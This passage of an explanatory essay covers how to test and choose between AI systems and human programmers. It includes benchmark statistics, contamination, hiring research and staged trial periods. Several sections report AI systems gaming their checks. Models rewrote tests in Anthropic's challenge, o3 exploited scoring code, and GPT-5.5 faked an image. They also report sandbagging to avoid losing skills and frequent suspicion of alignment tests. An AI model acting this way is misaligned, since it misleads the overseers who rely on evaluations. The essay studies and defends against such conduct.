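In 2025 METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers found that every passing attempt needed further work before a project could merge it into its main code. Common problems were missing tests, missing documentation and poor code quality.

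A larger METR study followed in 2026. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the benchmark's tests.

Maintainers are inconsistent too, so METR also showed them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had really merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore calculated

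adjusted acceptance = share of AI changes accepted ÷ share of human changes accepted

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 0.34 ÷ 0.68 = 50%. The estimate that maintainers would reject about half of the changes already includes this adjustment. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and they had no chance to revise their code after criticism, as a human programmer normally would. Newer models, or models allowed to revise, may do better.

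Tests and reviewers disagree because a test checks only what someone thought to write down. Suppose four of the firm's reports share the query that counts refunds twice. An AI system leaves the shared query alone and puts a corrected copy into each report. Every total is right and every test passes. But a reviewer would send this repair back, because the next time the refund rules change, a programmer will have to find and update four copies, and may miss one. Tests can also fail good work, for example because a correct report has a new column heading.

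Another AI system can't reliably replace the reviewer yet. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the Remote Labor Index, tried AI graders that it had adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. According to 新智元, the graders ranked the newer models roughly correctly but overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, and a grader could discover this only by opening the 3D model. On GDPval, the automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which experts agreed with each other. But it compared pairs of results and didn't have to decide whether a client would accept the work.

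Formal proofs are an exception. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Only gaps and errors make a proof fail, however polished or clumsy it is, so nobody needs to trust its author, whether human or AI. People still have to check that the theorem says what they meant, but reading one statement is much easier than checking a hundred pages of proof. For instance, Lean's basic subtraction for whole numbers from zero upwards gives 0 for 2 − 3, so a careless statement about differences can be true in Lean and false in ordinary arithmetic.

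Parts of the firm's work come close to this. For every past month, the refunds in the report should equal those in the ledger to the cent, and a script can check that for any repair. A query that passes may still mishandle some future refunds, but the check lets the staff programmer focus the review on what a script can't check, such as whether the next person will understand the code.

### How many tasks it takes to choose

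Suppose the firm triples its test to 60 defects and gives it to two AI systems. System A makes 45 acceptable repairs and system B makes 39, or 75% and 65%. If each system had its own random set of defects, the standard error of the difference would be

√(.75 × .25 ÷ 60 + .65 × .35 ÷ 60) = .083

or 8.3 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about −6 to +26 points, so B could easily be the better system. With success rates like these, each system would need about 166 defects before a gap of 10 points was twice its standard error.

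The same arithmetic applies to published results. The Remote Labor Index has about 240 projects, so the half-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra has a standard error of nearly 4 points and doesn't show which model is better. Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over Opus 5.5 is almost five times its standard error.

The firm can do better by giving both systems the same 60 defects. Some defects are harder than others, and with separate sets, one system may get more of the hard ones. With a shared set, the defects that both systems repair, or both fail to repair, no longer add any noise to the comparison. Only the defects on which they differ matter:

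standard error = √(only A + only B − (only A − only B)² ÷ n) ÷ n

where "only A" is the number of defects that only system A repaired, "only B" is the number that only system B repaired, and n is the number of defects in the test. Totals of 45 and 39 can come about in different ways.

| Repaired by both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Standard error | Chance of a split this uneven if the systems are equally good |
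|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 5.6 points | 15% |
| 39 | 6 | 0 | 15 | 3.9 points | 3% |

The last column treats each defect on which the systems differ as a coin toss. In the first row, a nine-to-three split isn't unusual enough to show which system is better. In the second row, A repaired every defect that B did and six more, which is fairly strong evidence that A is better.

Testing the systems on each defect several times would reduce the effect of luck, but the result would still depend on which 60 defects the firm drew. With the first result, the firm could add more defects or choose the cheaper system. It should also look at the 12 defects on which the systems differed. If the nine on which A did better were mostly bank imports and the three on which B did better were all tax calculations, the firm might use A for imports and test both systems on more tax defects before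 deciding which to use for those.

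## Keeping the test from being learned, leaked or gamed

Restoring 60 old defects takes weeks, so the firm will want to use its test more than once. But candidates can score higher without being better at the job if they have practised on similar tests, seen the questions, had help, or found a flaw in the scoring rule.

| Source of the higher score | Programmer | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Has taken several similar tests | Its developer trained it on thousands of similar tasks |
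| Known questions | A friend passed on the tickets | Its training data included the tickets and their repairs |
| Outside help | An AI assistant supplies answers during a call | The vendor's engineer corrects its work during a demonstration |
| Scoring flaw | Types the expected total into the report | Changes the script that checks the total |

### Practice and leaked questions

People usually do better the second time they take a cognitive ability test. According to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, the average gain is 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations on the same test and 0.22 to 0.23 on a different version. If the new version changes only surface features, the gain is often almost as large as on the same test. Changing the customers' names in the refund ticket would therefore do little to reduce the advantage of a programmer who has seen it before.

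Scores also rise on retests when a lot depends on the result. *Practice effects in medical school entrance testing* found that applicants in Australia and New Zealand gained about two-fifths of a standard deviation the first time they retook an admission test. In 2007 John Hausknecht and colleagues combined 50 studies and found larger gains when people had coaching as well as practice. Scores seem to level off at about the third attempt, according to research cited in *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*.

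These gains matter most when the pass mark is high. If 10% of first-time applicants pass, a gain of 0.40 standard deviations would let about 19% of equally able applicants pass on a second attempt. A gain of 0.23 would let about 15% pass.

Practice isn't cheating, and applicants who have never seen the format may score too low on their first try. The firm can reduce this disadvantage by sending every applicant a sample ticket and its scoring rule in advance.

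Leaked questions are harder to study, because people who use them rarely admit it. Scores rise more when people retake the same test than when they take a different version, and the difference suggests that having seen the questions adds 0.15 to 0.19 standard deviations. A leak that includes the answers could add much more. In 2002 the company behind the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, suspended the computer version in China, Taiwan and South Korea after finding websites where people had posted questions from memory.

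Training an AI system towards a benchmark is similar to coaching and may teach it a real skill. Contamination, where the questions or answers are in the training data, is more like a leak. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

### Hidden help in interviews

In a remote interview, an AI assistant can listen to the questions and show the candidate what to say. In a survey by the UK's Institute of Student Employers (ISE, 2026), 92% of employers suspected or confirmed misconduct by candidates, up from 78% two years earlier. Tech Times UK's *It's Like an Autocue* (2026) adds that 66% reported at least one graduate misusing AI in an interview. These figures don't show how many candidates cheat, because an employer with one case among thousands of applicants counts as much as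 an employer with hundreds of cases.

Tech Times UK quotes the head of a Manchester recruitment agency, who looks for pauses, filler phrases such as "That's a good question" and very formal language as signs of hidden help. But honest candidates also pause, especially when nervous. Suppose 20 of 200 candidates have hidden help, and 12 of those 20 show these signs, as do 27 of the other 180. An interviewer who rejected everyone with the signs would reject 39 people, 27 of them honest.

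*No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, 2026) reports a survey in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they thought were AI.

Many employers have changed the interview instead. In a survey reported by The Pragmatic Engineer, 58% of interviewers at large technology companies had changed their questions to make cheating with AI harder. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) cites an October survey by the job site ZipRecruiter, in which around 70% of 1,500 employers had moved skills tests to supervised or in-person sessions. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) reports that more than half of the employers in another survey had added an interview with a person, which slows hiring. Supervision also makes some people perform worse.

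An AI system can have hidden help too. A vendor might show only the best of ten attempts, or have an engineer adjust the instructions after each failure. The firm can avoid this by running the test itself and keeping the logs.

### Anthropic's take-home test

Sometimes the AI assistant can do the whole test. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Tristan Hume describes how this happened to a test Anthropic used to hire performance engineers, who make programs run faster on the chips that train its models. In November 2023 the company had more promising applicants than it could interview, so Hume spent two weeks designing the take-home test.

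Applicants had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and their score was the number of clock cycles it needed. They worked in their own editor with nobody watching, and they could use AI because they would use it on the job. Hume wanted the test to resemble the work and be fun, without requiring specialist knowledge. The program also had to allow many improvements, so that the result wouldn't depend on one clever idea and even strong applicants wouldn't run out of things to do.

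About 1,000 people took the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance team. One early applicant scored far above the others and, soon after joining, found a way around a bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from university. Hume doesn't report a validity coefficient, and these successes don't show how the rejected applicants would have done.

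By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored higher by leaving everything to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the time limit. Hume found the point where the problem became hard for Opus 4 and started a second version there. This version had a two-hour limit, mainly because four hours was hard to schedule.

The test remained usable for several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped because it wrongly concluded that no further improvement was possible. Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, and it found the trick it had missed. By the end of two hours it had matched the best human result, which came from an applicant who had used Claude. Hume's hint gave the model an advantage, since an applicant wouldn't normally know that a better answer existed. But Opus 4.5 also beat the human result within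 two hours in Anthropic's internal testing set-up.

The results show how much the set-up matters. Fewer cycles are better.

| Opus 4.5 on the second version | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Ordinary session, about equal to the best human in two hours | 1,790 |
| Two hours in Anthropic's testing set-up | 1,579 |
| 11.5 hours in that set-up | 1,487 |
| Many hours in an improved set-up | 1,363 |

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce and wanted applicants to work as they would on the job. Others suggested requiring applicants to do much better than Claude could alone. But people spent about half of the two hours understanding the problem, so they might have done best by letting Claude work alone.

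Hume first tried a harder problem based on a difficult optimisation from real work. Opus 4.5 found a solution that Hume hadn't thought of. After Hume changed the problem to rule out that solution, the model still solved it when given more thinking time. Engineers had struggled with similar problems for years, so the model had probably learned from many written examples.

The third version uses puzzles inspired by programming games. Applicants write very short programs with a tiny, unusual set of instructions, and they have to build their own debugging tools. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried on it, and colleagues confirmed that people could still outperform the model. According to Hume, early scores have matched the quality of applicants' past work well.

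Hume regretted giving up a realistic test, but wrote that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have." A model has seen more examples of tasks that resemble common work, so an unfamiliar puzzle distinguishes people from the model better. But the puzzle indicates ability indirectly instead of having candidates do a sample of the job.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published results on the puzzles for later models. In October 2026 TechSpot still mentioned only Opus 4.5's failure, although Anthropic had released stronger models. That month, a hiring manager at the company dropped coding interviews for one team. In *Hunger beats tenure*, Rieseberg (2026) explains that the interviews used to be a weak but useful predictor, but the team's most effective people now succeed regardless of how good they are at such tests. Range restriction could explain part of this, because the team includes few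 people who did badly in the interview.

The conflict is less serious when the firm is choosing an AI system. If a system learned to repair refund bugs from thousands of public examples, and the firm's bugs are similar, the firm benefits from that training. The firm only needs to make sure the system hasn't memorised the particular repairs in the test. It can use its own old tickets, which are realistic and, as long as nobody has published them, new to the system.

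### Passing the check without doing the work

Candidates can also exploit the way an employer scores them. Some hide keywords or instructions in their CVs in white text that software can read but people can't see. In October 2025, The New York Times reported that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in about 10% of the CVs it scanned with AI.

AI systems also sometimes game a test when a program scores their work. In January 2026 Anthropic released its original take-home test as a public challenge, and soon had to add a warning about language models cheating (Anthropic, 2026). All of the first day's entries below 1,300 cycles were invalid because, in each one, a model had changed the tests to make the problem easier.

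In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a larger set of other tasks. This may be because o3 could see the full scoring code in the first set and usually couldn't in the second. According to *JustGoal* (2026), developers of AI agents that speed up code for graphics chips now commonly use independent checks to catch such exploits.

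The firm should keep the scoring script where the candidate can't read or change it, and run the repair on a clean copy of the software. Because the scoring rule uses invoices the candidate hasn't seen, it will catch a program that always prints the expected refund total.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that code that passes automatic tests often isn't ready to use, so someone still has to read each system's repairs. If reading a repair takes half an hour, reading all 60 takes 30 hours for each system. The firm can save time by reading only the repairs on which two systems differ and a random sample of the rest.

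### Private, fresh and altered questions

Private questions are the simplest protection against contamination, but they are hard to keep secret, and outsiders can't check whether they are fair. Whenever the firm tests a system on the vendor's computers, the questions go there too, so the firm needs a contract that forbids the vendor from training on them. Vendors can also have access to the questions in independent tests. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and could see most of the problems and solutions.

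Fresh tasks are safer because a defect that first appeared last week can't be in the training data of a model released last month. The firm gets new defects anyway, but they come slowly, and it can't compare scores on them with scores on an older set because the older set may have been harder. A system with internet access could still find a published repair for a new defect in a widely used component.

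Altering an old question is quicker, but the alteration has to change the correct answer. For example, the firm could keep the complaint about refunds counted twice but change the cause, so that a clerk really has entered them twice. A system that has memorised the original fix will change the query and leave the duplicate entries in place.

Some AI models can score lower when the mathematics problems in a benchmark are replaced or changed. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new school arithmetic problems to match the difficulty of a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but many leading models did about as well on both sets. In 2025 Kaixuan Huang and colleagues changed harder problems so that the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 16.5 points lower on the changed problems, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking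 scored 12.9 points lower.

Contamination isn't the only possible reason for such a drop, since the altered problems may simply be harder. The firm can estimate how much of the drop is due to difficulty by giving both versions to programmers who have seen neither:

unexplained drop = AI system's drop − programmers' drop

If the AI system's score falls from 80% to 60% and the programmers' score falls from 70% to 65%, 15 points of the AI system's drop are unexplained. The firm would split the programmers into two groups and give each group one version, so that practice on one version doesn't help with the other.

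The effect was much smaller in a check on a more recent model. BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require searching the web, and some of the answers have leaked online. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 11 questions correctly with the help of leaks. When Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and asked those questions again, the model still got 8 right. Losing the other three lowers its overall score by about 0.24 percentage points, though this corrects only for the leaks Anthropic noticed.

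Developers can also remove questions a model appears to have memorised and compare scores on the rest. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview kept a large lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench however strictly Anthropic filtered the questions. This is good evidence that the newer model really is better, although the filter can miss questions a model has learned but does not repeat word for word.

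### When the best systems all pass

Even a secret test can stop being useful because the best candidates get nearly everything right. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the level saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best systems.

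The models can do the problems, so this isn't evidence that they cheated, but the test needs harder problems to rank them. Replacing it repeatedly takes a lot of work, as Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, found. Its *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* reports that Opus 4.5 solved almost all of the company's new take-home test in one attempt.

The firm has less need to keep making its test harder. If two AI systems both repair 58 of 60 representative defects, it can choose the cheaper one and keep the test as a minimum standard for new versions. It needs harder defects only if it plans to give the systems harder work.

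### When to allow help

A test should include whatever help is part of the job. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. A test without AI would be a poor measure of how someone does that kind of work. Google began letting candidates use its Gemini model in technical interviews in 2026, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026). The design company Canva made an AI-assisted interview mandatory in 2025, according to *A proposal* (2026).

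The scoring then has to show what the candidate contributes. In its AI-assisted interviews, Elicit looks at what candidates do first, whether they notice risks and whether they can explain their decisions. One strong candidate spotted a gap in the instructions and wrote down an assumption before asking an AI agent for any code. Others accepted long pieces of generated code after only glancing at them.

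The accounting firm can do something similar by choosing defects that its AI system usually fails to repair alone. If a programmer working with the system repairs them, the programmer has probably contributed to the repair. The firm could also give the programmer an AI-written repair with a hidden mistake and ask whether it is ready to release.

Employers may still have good reason to test some skills without AI. Elicit excludes it from some basic coding tasks and from conversations about values. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells candidates not to use it in take-home tests or live interviews unless the company says they may. The accounting firm might set one short repair task without AI, since its programmers will have to work without it if the service fails just before the month-end report is due.

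## Combining the results and running a trial period

By now the firm has several scores for each candidate, from structured questions, a knowledge test and a set of repaired defects. Most employers read everything, talk it over and choose whoever seems best. The alternative is to give each score a fixed weight and add them up.

### Formulas and overall impressions

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies in which experts and a formula predicted the same people's results from much the same information. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual results.

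| Outcome | Samples | Formula | Experts' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .44 | .28 |
| Promotion | 5 | .42 | .36 |
| Results in job training | 2 | .31 | .16 |
| Grade averages | 6 | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic results | 3 | .47 | .46 |

The formula had the higher raw correlation in 24 of the 25 samples, even though the experts knew the jobs and organisations and often had information that the formula left out. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 graduate students, whose teachers predicted their results better than the formula did.

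Some of the formulas had an unfair advantage because researchers had calculated their weights using data from the same people whose results the formulas then predicted. The averages in the table partly adjust for this. A stricter estimate of how the formulas would do with new people lowers their correlation with job performance to .40 and eliminates their lead in predicting promotion. The figures also can't be compared directly with the validity coefficients for single screens, because Kuncel and colleagues had too little information to correct for unreliable ratings or range restriction.

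Formulas don't beat human judgment by this much everywhere. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies.

Experts often have reasonable views about what matters, but they seem to lose accuracy mainly by applying those views inconsistently. A manager may give a lot of weight to one programmer's previous employer and hardly any to the next programmer's. Researchers can estimate the average weight an expert gives to each piece of information, then apply those weights to every candidate. The resulting formula usually predicts better than the expert it came from.

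If those departures are unrelated to performance, then

validity of judgement = validity of formula × correlation between judgement and formula

A correlation of .64 between the experts' judgements and the formula would be enough to reduce .44 to .28.

### What several screens add

Combining screens helps because they make different mistakes. If the firm puts two screens on the same scale and weights them equally, then

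combined validity = (validity of A + validity of B) ÷ √(2 + 2 × correlation between A and B)

If a structured interview has a validity of .42 and a work sample has a validity of .33, combining them with equal weight gives a validity of .47 when their scores correlate at .30. When the scores correlate at .80, the combined validity drops to .40, which is worse than using the interview alone. A second interview that assesses the same things may therefore add very little.

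Sackett and colleagues worked out the validity of every combination of five common screens, including each screen alone. The five were ability tests, measures of conscientiousness, questionnaires about people's backgrounds, structured interviews and integrity tests; work samples weren't included. The average validity was .47, compared with .51 under the older figures, so combinations lost much less in the revision than some single screens did. An employer gets the benefit of such a combination only if it sticks to the formula for combining the scores when it hires.

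### Scoring two finalists

The firm has hired too few programmers to calculate weights from its own records, but it can set them by judgement as long as it does so before seeing any scores. Kuncel and colleagues recommend basing weights on published research or the combined opinion of several experts, and note that predictions change little when the weights are somewhat wrong.

Suppose the firm pays its best human applicant, a programmer, for a week so that the applicant and the AI system both try to fix the same 20 defects. The firm has converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 100.

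| | Weight | Programmer | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured questions | 30% | 60 | 95 |
| Knowledge test | 20% | 70 | 95 |
| Work sample | 50% | 80 (16 of 20) | 55 (11 of 20) |
| Weighted total | | 72 | 75 |

The AI system has the higher total, even though nine of its 20 repairs failed, because its good answers made up for them. To prevent this, the firm's rule also requires at least 15 acceptable repairs, and the firm compares totals only among candidates who meet that minimum. It chose 15 because a bad repair costs it three times as much as a good one saves, so it loses money on anyone whose repairs succeed less than 75% of the time. Under this rule, the programmer gets the job.

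A minimum score is especially useful when people and AI systems compete, because the weights come mostly from research on people. A correct explanation is much weaker evidence of ability to do the work in an AI system than in a person.

With only 20 defects, luck still affects who passes. A candidate who repairs 80% of such defects in the long run would miss the minimum about one time in five, and one who repairs 60% would reach it about one time in eight.

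### Overruling the result

Managers who dislike the result will want to overrule it. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that let managers do this. The firms had introduced a test to help managers choose among applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Hoffman and colleagues couldn't reveal the exact job but compare it to data entry or call-centre work.

The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. After a firm introduced it, new employees stayed about 25% longer. This mattered to the firms because new employees spent their first weeks in paid training, and half of those who left did so within 99 days.

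Managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow ahead of a green, then divided the manager's total by the highest number possible. For example, a manager with ten green and ten yellow applicants might hire three greens and one yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of seven greens, which makes seven exceptions. Hiring four yellows would have made 40, so the manager's rate is 7 ÷ 40, or about 18%. The average rate was 22%.

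Among 445 managers, those whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time, even when the researchers compared managers at the same location. There is also some evidence from applicants whom managers passed over and hired later, who stayed longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, by about 14% if they were green and 12% if they were yellow.

The firms hadn't assigned managers at random to follow or ignore the test. The data also don't include job offers, so some yellow applicants may have been hired only because green ones turned the job down. However, the pattern held when the researchers looked only at cases with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy. They also found no sign that the exceptions produced faster workers, though they could measure output for only about a quarter of the people hired.

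The managers in this study rarely worked with the people they hired, and the job was simple. Hoffman and colleagues accept that a manager's impressions may be worth more in skilled work such as software repair.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a good reason to ignore a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but anyone can check that the leg is broken, and the effect is obvious. A feeling that a candidate "would fit in here" is a weaker reason to ignore a formula, because such feelings are common and hard to check.

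The accounting firm might learn that a vendor will withdraw the winning AI model next month. The formula doesn't account for that fact, and it is serious enough that the firm should choose something else. To prevent people from overruling the formula for weaker reasons, the firm can require them to write down the fact and its expected effect beforehand. Kuncel and colleagues recommend recording the reasons for exceptions so that employers can later check whether they were right.

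### What people can do and what they usually do

The programmer repaired 16 of 20 defects knowing that a job depended on the result. Psychologists call this maximum performance. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, list its conditions: people know that someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and work on a task short enough for them to stay focused. Typical performance is what people do over a long period when they aren't thinking about being evaluated.

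In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared the typical and maximum performance of supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance by the cashiers' speed and number of corrections on ordinary shifts, and maximum performance by timing them and counting their mistakes in short tests. The correlations between the two were only about .20, so a cashier two standard deviations above average in the test would be expected to be only 0.4 standard deviations above average on an ordinary shift.

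The true relationship may be stronger than this. Sackett later argued that very few studies had measured typical and maximum performance in the same way and at the same time. Beus and Whitman (2012) reviewed such studies in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance* and found that the strength of the relationship depends on the complexity of the task, the type of measure and the study setting.

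The usual explanation is that nearly everyone tries hard in a test, so the remaining differences are mostly in ability. Klehe and Anderson tested this with 138 people who spent an hour and a half looking up prices on two online shops. In the part designed to produce maximum performance, participants worked harder, and their performance depended less on effort and more on knowledge and skill.

Klehe and Latham (2008) found something similar over a longer period in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*. Business students rated each other's teamwork during their first term and during five days that called for maximum performance. Ability predicted both sets of ratings, but motivation predicted only the term ratings. Even a paid week of repairs may therefore reveal little about whether the programmer will still rerun the old reports during a dull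 month.

### When a model recognises a test

An AI system may behave differently if it recognises a test. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by staying within its permissions.

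The 96% figure makes good behaviour in those tests weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test. It doesn't show that the model behaved better than it would have in ordinary use, since a model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. Bad behaviour in the tests would still be a warning. It would also help to know how often the model suspects a test during real work, because if that were 96% too, the suspicion wouldn't help it tell tests from real work.

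Scores for skill are less open to this problem. A model can't repair a query just by guessing that it is being tested, so a repair that works on unseen invoices shows that the model can repair queries. It doesn't show that the model takes the same care with every ticket. A model can also do worse on purpose. In 2024 Apollo Research found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes gave wrong answers to arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of its arithmetic skills.

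The firm can measure the effect of a test label by taking 100 similar tickets and adding the words "This is an evaluation" to 50 of them at random. Suppose the system reruns all the old reports for 46 of the labelled tickets and 33 of the others. The difference is 26 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8, so the label almost certainly affects what the system does. Even if there had been no difference, the system might have recognised the unlabelled tickets as a test too, so the logs of real repairs are better evidence of how it behaves in normal use.

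### Running the trial

A trial period produces such logs. New York's teachers illustrate why this is worthwhile, since their first two years in the classroom predicted later results better than their certificates did. People know they are on trial, but a special effort is harder to keep up for three months than for a week.

Suppose the vendor releases a new version of the AI system that repairs 17 of 20 fresh defects. The firm decides to try it on part of the work, with the programmer it hired as the reviewer, and writes down the stages of the trial in advance.

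| Stage | What the AI system may do | What the programmer checks | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Repairs new defects on a copy of the software | Every repair | At least 27 of 30 are acceptable |
| Approval | Proposes changes to the live software | Every repair, before release | At least 95 of 100 are acceptable, with no serious error |
| Sampling | Releases repairs to bank imports and report layouts | One in five, chosen at random | None, since tax and payments always need approval |

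At every stage, the system has access only to what the task requires. It can't make payments, delete records or change the scripts that check its work. These limits should be built into the software, because the system might not follow written instructions.

The firm also decides in advance which errors are serious enough to end a stage. These are a wrong total that reaches the auditors and a reported check that doesn't appear in the logs. After either one, the system goes back one stage until someone has found the cause. Without a written rule, a manager who has come to depend on the system may excuse each error.

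Random checks miss isolated faults but are good at catching repeated ones. If the same fault occurs in ten repairs and the programmer checks one in five, the chance of missing all ten is .80¹⁰, or about 11%.

The programmer may also become less careful after approving dozens of good repairs. To measure this, a colleague can slip in a few repairs with deliberate faults and remove them before release. If the programmer catches eight of ten planted faults and four real ones in the same period, there were probably about five real faults in total.

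A new version of the model has to repeat the work sample and then the copy stage, because the old record belongs to a different system. The firm should ask the vendor for a fixed version and advance notice of changes. It can shorten the copy stage if the new version does at least as well as the old one on defects that are new to both.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose the system completes 300 repairs without a serious error. Its true failure rate might still be above zero, since a system that fails occasionally can have a lucky run. If each repair fails with probability p, independently of the others, then

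chance of no failures in n repairs = (1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 repairs and a failure rate of 1%, this is .99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At any higher rate, such a run would be even less likely. We can therefore put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three:

upper limit on the failure rate = 3 ÷ number of runs without a failure

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of .05, which is about −3. If one of the 300 repairs had failed, the limit would have risen to about 1.6%.

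The firm had 190 defects last year, so 300 real repairs would take about 19 months. The firm could get 300 runs in a day by having the system repair 20 old defects 15 times each, but these wouldn't be 300 independent tests of how it handles new defects. If the system repaired all 20 every time, the limit for new defects would be closer to the limit for 20 runs, about 14%.

The limit also applies only to work like that in the trial. If none of the 300 repairs involved tax, the run provides almost no evidence about tax repairs. The limit no longer holds if the firm restarts the count after every failure and reports only the final run, because even a poor system will eventually have a lucky run. The firm should restart only when it has changed the system.

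Even a 1% rate of serious errors may be too high. Over 190 repairs a year, it would mean about two serious errors on average and an 85% chance of at least one.

### Why copies fail together

The rule of three assumes that failures are independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a team makes 100 repairs a month and each has a 1% chance of being bad. If the team is ten programmers who work independently, it will average one bad repair a month and have more than five less than once in a thousand months.

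Suppose that copies of one AI system do the work and share every weakness. In the extreme case, all 100 repairs are good in 99 months out of 100 and bad in the remaining month. The average is still one bad repair a month, but the firm could go years without a failure and then have to correct all 100 repairs at once.

Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes. They work on different defects, and their answers vary by chance. But if the tax rules change and the model learned the old ones, all the copies could start making mistakes at once. In a team of ten human programmers, one might have read about the change and warned the rest. A second copy of the model is a poor reviewer here, since it may approve the same mistake.

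The firm can limit the damage by releasing repairs in small batches and comparing report totals with the ledger after each batch. It can also have a programmer or a different company's model review the work, though different models make some of the same mistakes. Whenever the tax rules change, tax repairs should go back to the copy stage, however well the system has performed.

### Records that events decide

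Forecasting contests are a public example of such a record. Competitors give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score those probabilities once the outcomes are known, so a persuasive argument doesn't improve the score of a wrong forecast. The answers can't leak to a model, because they don't exist when it makes its forecast.

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson compares professional forecasters with AI forecasting systems, or bots, on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The teams may still have differed on some subjects, and a good forecaster may be bad at other work, such as repairing software. But an employer who needs forecasts can learn more from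 this record than from hearing either side explain its methods.

The accounting firm can keep a similar record of its managers' judgement. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that people who assess candidates for rare and complex jobs should make specific predictions that someone can check later. Before each stage of the trial, every manager could write down the chance that the AI system will meet the condition for the next stage, and the chance that each of its next ten repairs will still hold a month later. The firm can also use the formula to make forecasts from the system's success rate on each kind of defect. If one manager's forecasts are consistently more accurate than the formula's, the firm has reason to let that manager overrule it more often. Collecting enough forecasts to compare could take many years with human hires, but with 190 defects a year, the firm would have about 16 repairs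 to score each month.
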